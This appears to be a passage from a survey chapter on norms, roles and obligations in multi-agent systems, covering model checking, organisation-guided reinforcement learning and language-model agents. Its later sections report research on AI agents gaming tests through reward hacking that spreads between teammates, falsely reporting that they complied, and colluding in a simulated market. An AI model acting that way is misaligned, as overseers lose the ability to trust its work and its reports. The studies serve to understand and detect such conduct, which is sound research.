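Each worked example so far follows one run of a system, but a fault may appear only when the agents act in a different order. The examples also do not show whether a specification can make agents cooperate when they otherwise would not. Researchers have looked for evidence by checking every possible run of small systems and by training agents under an organisation and measuring what they do.

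### How model checking works

Model checking automatically checks whether a precisely stated property holds in every run of a system with finitely many states. Jensen used Agent Java PathFinder, a tool that executes the agents' own program code. When several agents could act next, the tool can try one, follow that run to its end, and then back up and try another.

The properties use two temporal operators, □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually", and operators for an agent's mental state. For example, B(alice, wabs) means that Alice believes the abstract is written. Jensen added an operator for an agent's options and another, Org(ag, f), which means that agent ag has f among its organisational beliefs. AORTA records roles, obligations and violations in these beliefs.

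### The AORTA study of 2015

Jensen applied the tool to his two-agent version of the paper-writing organisation, with Alice as editor and Bob as writer. The system had 251 states, and he checked twelve properties, each in two ways. In the first, the tool explored the system "on the fly" while checking the property. In the second, it built the complete set of states beforehand, which took about ten minutes, and then checked the property against that set. These are six of the twelve:

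| Property | Result | States explored on the fly | Time on the fly | Time with all states built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice eventually becomes the editor | Holds | 6 | 14 s | Under 10 ms |
| Alice eventually becomes a writer | Fails | 11 | 40 s | Under 10 ms |
| If Alice is obliged to write the abstract, she eventually believes she has | Holds | 251 | 8 min 46 s | 0.11 s |
| Every obligation is eventually fulfilled | Holds | 251 | 10 min 33 s | 2.74 s |
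| Alice eventually believes the submission version is done | Holds | 167 | 8 min 34 s | Under 10 ms |
| All the properties that hold, combined | Holds | 251 | 13 min 10 s | 15.81 s |

The second property should fail, because Alice only ever wants to be the editor. It is a useful control, since a tool that passed every property would have passed this one too.

The property about obligations has this form, repeated for every obligation in the system:

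□(Org(ag, obl(ag, role, obj, deadline)) → ◇B(ag, obj)).

In words, whenever an agent has an obligation on record, it will eventually believe that it has achieved the objective. This is less impressive given how the agents are programmed. Both agents always commit to the objectives they are obliged to achieve, and their plans cannot fail. Each plan can be used in any circumstances and has a single step, which adds the belief that the objective is achieved. For example, Alice "writes" the abstract by coming to believe that she has written it.

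The study therefore shows that AORTA's mechanism works in this example. Obligations turn into options and then into goals, and the agents tell each other what they need to know. The agents finish their paper, and Alice commits only to objectives she is obliged to achieve, so the result can't be explained trivially by obligations never arising. But the study provides no evidence that obligations make agents cooperate, since Jensen had programmed both agents to comply. If he had programmed Bob to ignore the duty to write sections, the property would have failed.

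The property also leaves out the deadline. Alice's obligation to write the abstract has the first draft as its deadline, but the property would hold even if she wrote the abstract after the draft. To check for lateness, a designer could use

□¬Org(alice, viol(alice, editor, wabs)),

which means that Alice never has a record of violating this obligation. Jensen's language can express this, but it is not among his twelve properties.

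The same kind of check could have exposed the false records in the bridge tender. A designer could model a tender in which Bob always bids on time, then check whether Eve ever records a violation by him. The tool should find a run in which she does, because the deadline arrives before Dave's message.

Larger systems are harder to check. Jensen found that an AORTA cycle ran about ten times slower inside the tool than outside it, and he hoped to see the method tried on more than a handful of agents. The tool also treated each AORTA cycle as a single step, so it could not check what happened between one rule and the next. Rewriting AORTA in the tool's own framework would help with both problems, but Jensen pointed out that the tool would then verify a copy that might not be equivalent to the software people use.

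### Checking the organisation as well as the agents

In the AORTA study, the organisation exists only in the agents' records. The earlier paper *Model Checking Normative Agent Organisations* (Dennis, Tinnemeier and Meyer, 2009) models the organisation as a separate program that stores the facts of the situation, applies rules that classify some situations as violations, and imposes sanctions.

Their example is the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle about shared resources. Agents sit at a round table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs two to eat. If they all pick up the stick on their right and wait for the other, nobody ever eats. To prevent this deadlock, a norm requires odd-numbered agents to pick up their right stick first and even-numbered agents their left. An agent that starts with the wrong stick loses its food. As a reward, an agent with no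 food and no sticks gets a new helping.

Dennis and her co-authors checked three properties in three versions of the system, each with three agents:

| Property | Agents that follow the norm | Agents that all start with the right stick | Agents that act almost at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all the agents hold their right sticks, or all hold their left, at least one has eaten | True | False | False |
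| A punished agent never has food | True | True | False |
| After a violation, an agent either never has food again or gets a reward | True | True | True |

When all the agents start with the right stick, agent 2 breaks the norm and loses its food, but deadlock can still occur. The sanction comes after agent 2 has picked up the stick, and its program doesn't take sanctions into account. In this experiment, the norm prevents deadlock only among agents programmed to follow it.

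The random agents reveal a weakness in the sanction. An agent that loses its food can put the stick back on the table, and it then qualifies for the reward because it has neither food nor sticks. A self-interested agent could do this deliberately, so the punishment would do little more than delay it.

As printed, the third property concerns agents that hold their left stick without their right, which is the wrong order only for odd-numbered agents. It therefore does not cover agent 2's violation in the second version.

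Modelling both sides also uncovered a bug. At first, the organisation sent no reply when an agent reached for a stick that another agent was holding. Agents trying to follow the norm could then assume they had the stick, reach for the other one, and break the norm by accident. Dennis and colleagues note that the bug would have been difficult to detect without access to the agents' internal states, because the property that revealed it does not hold for agents in general.

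In an open system, nobody has that access. Random agents can stand in for unknown ones, but they make checking much slower. Checking the third property took about an hour for each of the other versions. With random agents it took 15 hours and covered 256,049 states, even though each agent could take at most five actions. Dennis and colleagues suggest that designers could instead publish a verified, norm-abiding agent as a guide for outside developers. This would help developers who want their agents to comply, but it would not stop other agents from breaking the norms.

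### Training agents to fit Moise roles

The agents in these studies have explicit beliefs and goals that the tool can inspect. A reinforcement learning agent instead has a policy, which maps observations to actions. It tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually adjusts the policy to collect more reward. The designer does not write the policy and may find it hard to interpret.

MOISE+MARL, the framework presented in *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applies Moise roles and goals to such agents. Its designers start from a standard model in which all the agents share one reward, so the agents have no conflicting interests to begin with. Training then works as follows:

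1. The designer assigns each agent a role and links the role to missions that it may or must pursue.
2. At each step, the agent receives an observation. A "role action guide" lists the actions expected of the role, given this observation and the agent's history. It also gives a "hardness" between 0 and 1.
3. With a probability equal to the hardness, the framework allows only the expected actions. Otherwise, it allows any action.
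4. A "role reward guide" can subtract a penalty if the agent chooses an unexpected action.
5. A "goal reward guide" adds a bonus if the agent's history contains a sequence that is characteristic of one of its goals.
6. The learning algorithm updates the policy, using the environment's reward plus these bonuses and penalties.

(The published formula swaps the two cases in step 3, so that a hardness of 1 would leave the agent unrestricted. The paper's description in words gives the version above.)

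In a team cooking game, for example, a designer could restrict the agent in the server role to moving and delivering dishes, and give it a bonus for each completed delivery.

The framework treats an obligation, unusually, as a permission with a much larger bonus. It multiplies the bonuses for a mission by 1/(1 − p + ε), where ε is a small positive number and p appears to be 1 for an obligation and 0 for a permission. If ε is 0.01, the multiplier is 100 for an obligation and about 1 for a permission. The designer can limit the period in which an obligation applies. An agent that neglects an obligatory mission misses the bonus, but the framework records no violation and imposes no later duty to make up for it.

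### The experiments and their results

The researchers used four simulated environments, each with its own organisational specification. In Predator-Prey, several predators try to catch prey together. In Overcooked-AI, the cooking game, agents take the roles of chef, assistant and server. In Warehouse Management, transporters and inventory managers organise deliveries. In the cyber-defence simulation, agents protect a network from attack.

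In each environment, the researchers first trained agents without an organisation, using four learning algorithms called MADDPG, MAPPO, Q-Mix and COMA. They kept the algorithm that earned the most reward and used it to train new agents under the specification. With a hardness of 1, the results were:

| Environment | Algorithm | Reward without → with organisation | Violation rate | Organisational fit |
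|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey | MADDPG | 200.1 → 245.8 | 12.3% → 0% | 0.43 → 0.87 |
| Overcooked-AI | MAPPO | 348.2 → 391.2 | 7.1% → 0% | 0.48 → 0.91 |
| Warehouse Management | Q-Mix | 257.4 → 307.1 | 7.8% → 0% | 0.50 → 0.90 |
| Cyber-defence | COMA | 162.4 → 188.9 | 12.2% → 0% | 0.45 → 0.83 |

Rewards rose by 12% to 23%, and the agents' results varied less between episodes. The paper defines this reward as a measure of success at the environment's own goals. If the totals nevertheless include the goal bonuses, part of the increase comes from the bonuses.

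At a hardness of 1, the framework removes every unexpected action before the agent chooses, so the violation rate is zero by design. This is regimentation, and the result confirms that the software blocks the actions it should.

A better test of learned compliance would penalise forbidden actions but leave them available. The paper's closest result is for Overcooked-AI with a hardness of 0, where the violation rate was 7.1%, the same as without any organisation. It is unclear whether the penalty was active in this case, because the formula applies it in full at a hardness of 0 but the written description implies that it disappears. The published figures therefore do not show that penalties reduced violations.

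The researchers also conclude that MAPPO and MADDPG behave more stably than Q-Mix, but each algorithm's results under an organisation come from a different environment, so they are not directly comparable. The standard deviation of the reward was also higher for MADDPG (15.2) than for Q-Mix (13.8), which does not fit the conclusion.

### What organisational fit measures

Organisational fit is a score for how well one can describe the agents' behaviour in terms of roles and goals. To calculate it, a method called TEMM works backwards from what the trained agents did in test episodes:

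1. It groups agents whose histories share a long common sequence, and treats each group as an inferred role.
2. It groups the situations that successful teams pass through, and selects some of them as inferred goals.
3. It measures how far the agents' actual behaviour departs from the inferred roles and from the inferred goals, and adds the two results to get the overall fit.

The fit roughly doubled in every environment, but this is weaker evidence of cooperation than it may seem. If the framework allows a server only a few actions, servers' histories will be similar whether or not the team works well. The researchers also adjusted the grouping methods by hand.

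Fit compares behaviour with the inferred roles, which may differ from the ones the designer wanted. A separate consistency score compares the inferred specification with the original and ranges from 0.76 in cyber-defence to 0.89 in Overcooked-AI. This score is better evidence that the roles had the intended effect. The researchers also watched the agents in the environments they could display and saw them behave as their roles required. They acknowledge that the results may be biased because they designed the specifications to cover every observation, so the agents never faced a situation for which their role gave no guidance.

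### Separating roles from extra reward

The increase in reward could come from the division of labour, from the smaller choice of actions, or from the bonuses for intermediate progress. The paper includes one comparison that helps. AGR+MARL, a version based on a simpler organisational model, uses roles but no explicit goals. Combining its results with the others gives:

| Environment | No organisation | Roles only | Roles and goals | Share of the increase with roles only |
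|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey | 200.1 | 208.4 | 245.8 | 18% |
| Overcooked-AI | 348.2 | 348.9 | 391.2 | 2% |
| Warehouse Management | 257.4 | 278.6 | 307.1 | 43% |

In Overcooked-AI, the environment with the most obvious division of labour, roles alone made almost no difference to the reward. The researchers take the comparison as evidence that intermediate goals matter. But the training implements goals only as reward bonuses, so the comparison cannot distinguish the effect of an organisation's goals from that of extra reward along the way.

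The missing condition is goal bonuses without roles. A complete experiment would train agents with roles only, goals only, both and neither, using the same algorithm and scoring every team by the environment's original reward. If the bonuses alone produced most of the improvement, roles would account for little of it, though Moise would still be a convenient way to write the bonuses down. If roles and goals together did much better than their separate results would predict, that would suggest that roles help agents use the goals.

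Another control would shuffle the roles among the agents at the start of each training episode. The team would face the same restrictions, but no agent could specialise in one role. A drop in performance would indicate that stable roles help beyond reducing the number of actions to explore.

### Later work by the same group

Julien Soulé, the lead author of the MOISE+MARL paper, and several of his co-authors also propose using training to help design organisations. In *A MARL-based Approach for Easing MAS Organization Engineering* (Soulé, Jamont and colleagues, 2025), the designer simulates the environment, trains agents in it, and works out which roles and goals emerged. For example, the designer might find that predators catch more prey when one leads and the others follow. The designer then discards the noise and writes new agents by hand, based on the discovered organisation.

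They write the final agents by hand because trained agents may behave unexpectedly, while hand-written ones allow the safety guarantees that sensitive environments require. This division of work seems sensible, since training can search for a good organisation in an environment the designer does not understand well, and a model checker can then examine the resulting agents if the system is small enough.

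A more recent method, MAMAD, builds on MOISE+MARL and ends by transferring the system to real-world deployment. Soulé and his co-authors describe it as an optimisation problem in which agents maximise reward while respecting Moise roles and goals. They report that the resulting systems performed as expected and complied with the design requirements, with less manual work. The group has built a software platform, CybMASDE, around the method. *Streamlining Resilient Kubernetes Autoscaling with Multi-Agent Systems via an Automated Online Design* (Soulé, 2025) addresses the practical problem of adjusting the computing resources of cloud services as demand changes.

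### Following an obligation or being shaped by it

A policy in MOISE+MARL takes an observation and returns an action. It does not take the organisational specification as input, so the agent cannot look up its obligations, compare them with its other goals, or notice that someone has changed them. If the kitchen's designer decided that servers must also chop vegetables, an AORTA agent with the new rule in its specification would record the obligation on its next cycle and could then decide what to do about it. A trained server would carry on as before until the designer retrained it or changed its list of available actions.

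In this sense, the obligation has shaped the agent without the agent following it. For many purposes that is enough. A warehouse owner wants the parcels delivered and may not care whether a robot represents its duty to deliver them. Whether an agent represents its duties matters more when the rules change, or when the agent has to explain why it broke one.

Verification and training also justify different degrees of confidence in agents' compliance. Verification checks every run of a model, including rare ones, but its results apply only to agents that match the model. Training can make compliance likely without requiring an explicit program to inspect, but the evidence for that compliance comes from test episodes, and new situations may differ from those.

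In a traffic simulation described in *Auditable Institutional Coordination with Episodic Memory for Robust Evacuation* (Sultimov, 2026), a coordinator trained by reinforcement learning evacuated 92.5% of people under familiar conditions, but only 32.7% when both the hazard and the road layout changed. Strategies that used explicit rule sets evacuated 74.3%. A policy that has learned to comply with norms could fail in the same way, although the study measured evacuation rather than compliance.

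Explicit rules were not sufficient either. Reusing remembered rule sets without adapting them to the new roads achieved only 39.2%. A simple repair that accounted for the new layout raised this to 92.4% without retraining. The advantage of the rules was that the system could repair them directly.

A direct test of MOISE+MARL would be to remove the restrictions and bonuses after training and count violations. The zero rates above do not predict the result, because at a hardness of 1 the agents never try a forbidden action and so never learn that it brings a penalty. Their policies may choose it once it becomes available. Agents trained at a lower hardness would have had a chance to learn to avoid it.

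That test would show whether the agent still complies once the restrictions are removed, but not whether it responds to the rule itself. To test that, the designer would have to change the specification after training and see whether the agent's behaviour changes with it. The agent could pass only if it received the specification as an input and had learned to act on many specifications.

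## Roles and obligations for language-model agents

Most new software agents run on large language models, which are networks trained on huge amounts of text to continue a given text. Other software turns the model's output into actions, such as running code or sending a message. Unlike a policy trained with MOISE+MARL, which never receives the specification, a language model can take a description of its role as input. But nobody can look up its beliefs or intentions, as a programmer can with a BDI agent, so the organisation has to track obligations differently.

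### A role as a paragraph of text

Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, compare language models with older knowledge-based systems, which had one operation for adding a fact and another for asking a question. An added fact stayed in the system until someone removed it. Language models have no real equivalent of the operation for adding facts. If a user tells a model that Google has a new chief executive, it can write a suitable welcome letter in the same conversation, but the next user will get the old name. Retraining can change the information stored in the model, but it is expensive and alters the whole model.

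AORTA's rules need the missing operation because they store each obligation as a fact. An obligation recorded only in a model's conversation is lost when the session ends or the text grows too long for the model to process.

The role is usually part of the prompt, the text the model receives before it acts. In a simulated company from *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (2026), one prompt gives an agent the role of Chief Product Officer and makes it responsible for strategic decisions and leadership across departments. The prompts also contain goals, constraints and personal details such as a name and education. This resembles AORTA's role predicate, except that the responsibilities are phrases the model has to interpret.

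Gürcan and Challenger (2026), in *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, argue that a label such as "caregiver" is too abstract to guide a model. They recommend a "persona description" with separate fields for values, goals, responsibilities and boundaries. One part of the description stays stable, while another receives current information at each step from stores outside the model, including a store of commitments. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but it suggests a practical arrangement in which software keeps the record of commitments and copies the active obligations into the prompt before each decision.

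However, an agent can read an obligation without adopting it. An AORTA agent commits to an objective by adding it to its goals, and anyone with access to the program can check that it has done so. A language model may write that it will meet the deadline, but this does not guarantee that it will act accordingly.

### Dividing the work between software and model

Consider a software team in which a testing agent has to check new code for privacy leaks within 24 hours of its submission. Ordinary software can do much of the tracking, but some cases need judgement from a model or a person:

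| Step | What ordinary software can do | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Notice that someone has submitted code | Decide whether a customer's message is a complaint |
| Objective | Notice that the tests ran and a report exists | Decide whether the tests would reveal a leak |
| Deadline | Compare the time limit with the clock | Turn "as soon as you reasonably can" into a time |
| Record | Store each obligation, its state and the time of each event | Nothing, once the other steps are settled |
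| Sanction | Deduct points or withdraw access | Decide whether the agent had a good excuse |

The deadline and the record belong outside the model, because a clock and a database handle them exactly and with little computation. A Moise platform could do this without changes, since it does not need access to the agents' internal workings. Whether software can check the condition and the objective depends largely on their wording. A designer can replace "the code is safe" with "the tests pass", which software can check, but an agent can then fulfil the obligation with unsafe code that passes the tests.

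Software can also regiment what language models do. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a system of seven roles in which the architecture, not the prompt, controls what information each role can see. Only the Concierge role may ask the user for clarification. *Org-Agent* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes account of each user's identity, authority and access permissions. It also orders subtasks by their dependencies, much as Moise does when enabling goals.

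Cranefield and Oren (2026) propose in *Designing for Accountable Agents* that agents discuss what happened before any sanction. They draw on research about human institutions, where the person responsible gives an account, answers questions about it, and only then receives a judgement. Language models could make this discussion practical because they can ask and answer questions in ordinary language. They can also produce a plausible false account, so a log kept by the platform should settle the facts where it can.

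### The case for explicit organisations

In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) argue that language-model agents need the explicit roles, norms and institutions of earlier multi-agent research. Their main reason is that nobody can guarantee what a language model will do. An agent asked to book flights for a conference might choose sensible times once, and the next time choose a return flight on the last morning of the conference because it is cheap. They think a bad action can be worse than none, because other agents may build on it before anyone notices.

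They also object to agents coordinating in ordinary language. Suppose a man wants to avoid a visitor, and his software assistant asks the host's assistant when the visitor will arrive. The man wants the host's assistant only to look up the time, but it might ask the visitor and explain why. Older agent languages have separate message types for asking an agent to look something up and asking it to question someone else.

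Dignum and Dignum therefore suggest starting with a traditional agent, letting a language model handle the practical details, and having the agent check the result. They report no experiments. Their table comparing the two traditions lists norms, institutions and roles as "not modeled" in current language-model systems. That description was already too sweeping by 2026, given systems such as Zhuang and colleagues'.

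Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, propose a design of this kind. Their coding agent is a BDI agent whose plans can call a language model. For example, one plan applies only if the model judges a task feasible, and its body asks the model to write the code. A separate component checks norms at three points:

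- **Goals.** It rejects or revises a goal that would require storing private data against a norm.
- **Plans.** It filters out a plan that would write secret keys into the code.
- **Actions.** If a logging tool records users' addresses by mistake, it detects the violation and triggers a repair.

In Dam and colleagues' system, each norm has a subject, an object, a condition and a required result, but no field for a deadline. When a team leader promises to review code within 24 hours, the system translates the promise into C(TeamLead, CodingAgent, PR\_Submitted, Review\_Within\_24h). The time limit appears only in the name of the result, so a program cannot check it against a clock until someone makes it a separate term, as in AORTA's formula. Dam and colleagues had built the core components but not yet evaluated them.

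In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) want a system that works even if agents do not care about norms. They cite Moise+ as a predecessor. A public file, the manifest, lists the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and the evidence that moves it from one to another. In their terms, a prohibition in a prompt is a norm without an "or else", and the manifest adds the consequence.

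The paper makes the familiar argument about fines that a self-interested agent complies when the sanction is greater than anything it could gain from a violation. It assumes that violations are always detected. The paper is conceptual and leaves the experiments to a companion paper.

### A test of fines in a simulated market

In the companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas on pairs of firms run by language models and selling two products. In each round, both firms choose how much of each product to make, and prices fall as output rises. They can raise their profits by dividing the market so that each dominates one product. Earlier researchers had found that language models do this without being told to collude.

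The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings, with 90 runs under each of three regimes. In the first, firms maximised profit. In the second, their prompts also forbade collusion. In the third, an ordinary program monitored output and market shares and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Each round, it also told the firms their current standing and how to recover it.

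| | No rule | Rule in the prompt | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The rule in the prompt made little difference on average. The score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 between two Grok-4 Fast firms, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 between two GPT-5 Mini firms. Monitoring and sanctions lowered the score in all six pairings. They did not fully deter the firms, since the program still imposed 427 fines and intervened in 81 of the 90 runs.

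The third regime combined fines with a fresh notice every round, so the experiment cannot show how much the fines contributed. A regime with notices but no fines would help separate their effects. The monitoring program and the collusion score also rely on the same market measures, which firms might learn to satisfy without competing. For example, relief from a fine requires a concentration index of at most 0.65, and two firms that split each product's sales 77 to 23 would meet that condition. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

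All the firms had the same role, and the norm set no deadline for completing a piece of work. The experiment therefore supports monitoring and sanctions but provides no evidence about dividing work among roles.

### Can a system built on optimisation respond to norms?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that language models trained with human feedback cannot respond to norms at all. In this training, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings as a single score, and the first model learns to produce answers that score highly. The argument has five premises:

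1. A norm is more than a list of rules. "Do not assert things without evidence" applies in situations that nobody has listed.
2. A system governed by norms must treat some limits as non-negotiable, not as costs to weigh against benefits.
3. It must stop when it is about to cross such a limit. The mechanism that stops it cannot be another calculation, because a faulty system cannot reliably calculate that it is faulty, and each checker would need a checker of its own.
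4. Training reduces all values to one score. If an answer can gain 101 points for pleasing the user by giving up 100 for accuracy, the system will give up accuracy.
5. When the system runs, it always continues towards a high-scoring output and has no separate way to stop.

Sarma concludes that more training or larger models cannot help, and that a safety filter only manages the system from outside.

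The second premise is stronger than many organisations need. The book-buying agent that weighs a cancellation fee against its reputation would not satisfy it, but an organisation can still influence that agent by changing the fee.

The fourth and fifth premises seem weaker. The score guides training, but a model in use normally produces its answer without running the scoring model. Training could have left it disposed to refuse certain requests whatever the benefits. Sarma similarly points out that evolution selected human brains for reproductive success, but people do not calculate that success when they act. Sarma replies that a trained refusal is still a weighted preference, which is why cleverly worded prompts can overcome it. But people also give way under pressure, and Sarma treats this as a failure to use a capacity they have. Sarma needs an independent reason for treating the two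 cases differently.

A model can also write that it will not continue. Sarma would call this imitation, and holds that observation can show when a model lacks the required mechanism but can never confirm that it has one. On this view, no test result could count in a model's favour. An organisation that only needs its agents to report faulty work can reasonably accept reliable behaviour without evidence of the mechanism.

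Even if Sarma is right, software could still track deadlines and impose sanctions, since neither depends on the agent's understanding. But the organisation could no longer rely on an agent's own judgement in unforeseen cases, such as those where disobedience is justified. Sarma wants people to verify every important output, but warns that under time pressure they start checking only its surface features.

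### Norms in ordinary language

Others think that language models can reason about norms but that formal norms do not suit them. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) assume that formal systems are limited to simplified settings because people have to translate norms into logic by hand, and that language models can interpret norms in context without this translation. They build on Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield's *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (2024), which proposed using language models to discover norms and reason about compliance.

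The first premise is convincing for social norms such as queueing, which have countless exceptions, but less convincing for the paper-writing organisation, which needs only eight norms. The problem with the second premise is that a model may interpret the same sentence differently on different occasions, and two agents may disagree about its meaning, but a dispute over whether a review was late needs a single answer.

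The two approaches can work together if a model translates a promise into a formal obligation and software then tracks it. But someone should check the translation. Chowdhury and colleagues mention an earlier study in which ChatGPT extracted norms from contracts but sometimes invented content or lost important distinctions.

### How well models recognise violations

Chowdhury and colleagues tested five models on 30 short stories and 30 comic strips about familiar norms, such as knocking before entering a room. Characters keep or break the norm, and bystanders may praise, advise or scold them. The models answered eight questions about each story, including what the norm was and whether anyone had broken it. Two of the researchers agreed on the correct answers. Outside readers checked some of these answers and almost always agreed with them.

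| Model | Correct on text | Correct on images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.75% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 97.5% | 85.41% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 76.66% |
| Average of all five models | 95.33% | 83.58% |

The hardest stories involved metanorms, which are norms about enforcing other norms. In these stories, someone scolds both the violator and the bystanders who tolerated the violation. Median accuracy on them was 75%, compared with 95.8% for ordinary violations. An agent needs this kind of reasoning to notice that an editor has failed to sanction a writer. But the study had only five metanorm stories in each format, and the five models it tested are now old.

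Violations are harder to find in less tidy material. *CompliBench* (2026) tests whether models can judge if a dialogue system has followed its guidelines. GPT-5 was very accurate when the system complied but did worse at detecting violations, and most other models had the same weakness. A much smaller, specially trained model detected violations better than GPT-5 in every domain, but its accuracy over whole conversations about airlines was only about 51%, which was still the best result in that domain.

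Overall accuracy can hide a model's weakness at finding violations. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) tested four models on checking software against earlier design decisions. They were 83% to 91% accurate, but most cases were compliant, and all four did worse on the rest. If 90 of 100 cases comply, a model that always answers "compliant" is 90% accurate and never finds a violation.

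A model may also interpret a norm correctly but fail to detect a breach of it. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) measures a detector called Jev on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On one set of privacy cases, Jev scored 0.989 for understanding the norms but 0.728 for detecting violations. Part of the gap comes from a strict labelling rule that counts any mention of a certain character as a leak.

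Agents' own reports are not a reliable way to detect violations. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined what agents reported after breaking rules in simulated work. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance in 12 of 20 runs, and Muse Glimmer 30B in 12 of 19. Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never did so, but they had only 10 and 5 runs in the samples. A Moise platform that accepts reports without checking them would have recorded the false ones as fulfilled obligations.

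### Cheating that spreads between agents

AORTA relies on agents to detect one another's violations, and a team of language models could do the same to catch violations that a single judge misses. However, Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that agents often copy the violations they see.

Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In 17 experiments, Vaid gave 20,111 agents, mostly running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, programming problems in which one visible test was wrong. Every correct solution failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to tailor code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Cheating agents made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test required.

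Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check marked as accepted if it passed the visible tests. These are some of the results, taken from several experiments:

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater | 68% |
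| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Some agents cheated before they had seen any other agent do it. Vaid traced this largely to the team instructions, which included a promise to accept any code that passed the visible tests. With this promise and an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions left out the promise. The instructions forbade cheating, but code that cheated still passed the check.

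Agents may treat acceptance as permission, since they copied the same cheat much more often when the record marked it as accepted. They may also copy the code because it shows them a method that passes, since most still copied the cheat when it was marked as rejected.

When agents continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. An organisation that stores its obligations outside the agents could replace agents this way without losing track of the work.

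Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

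Warnings from other agents did help, especially early. When the record had no labels, one warning in the team chat reduced the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted one. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and ensuring that warnings arrive before acceptance. For an organisation platform, this means checking work before recording an obligation as fulfilled.

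Vaid did not test an organisational model. The agents had no distinct roles with duties to report violations, and the only consequence of cheating was a rejected submission. The audit note mentioned a penalty but also reversed the acceptance, so we cannot tell from its effect whether penalties deter cheating. The agents that gave warnings had been assigned to do so, so we also cannot tell whether agents would warn one another unprompted.

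The results still show a risk in peer enforcement. An agent has to look at a teammate's work to judge it, and may then copy the violation it was supposed to report. An organisation could assign the checking to a reviewer that does not do the same kind of work, and tell the other agents only who violated which obligation. AORTA's violation records already have this form, since they contain the agent, the role and the objective but not the offending code. Vaid leaves for future research whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would stop the copying.
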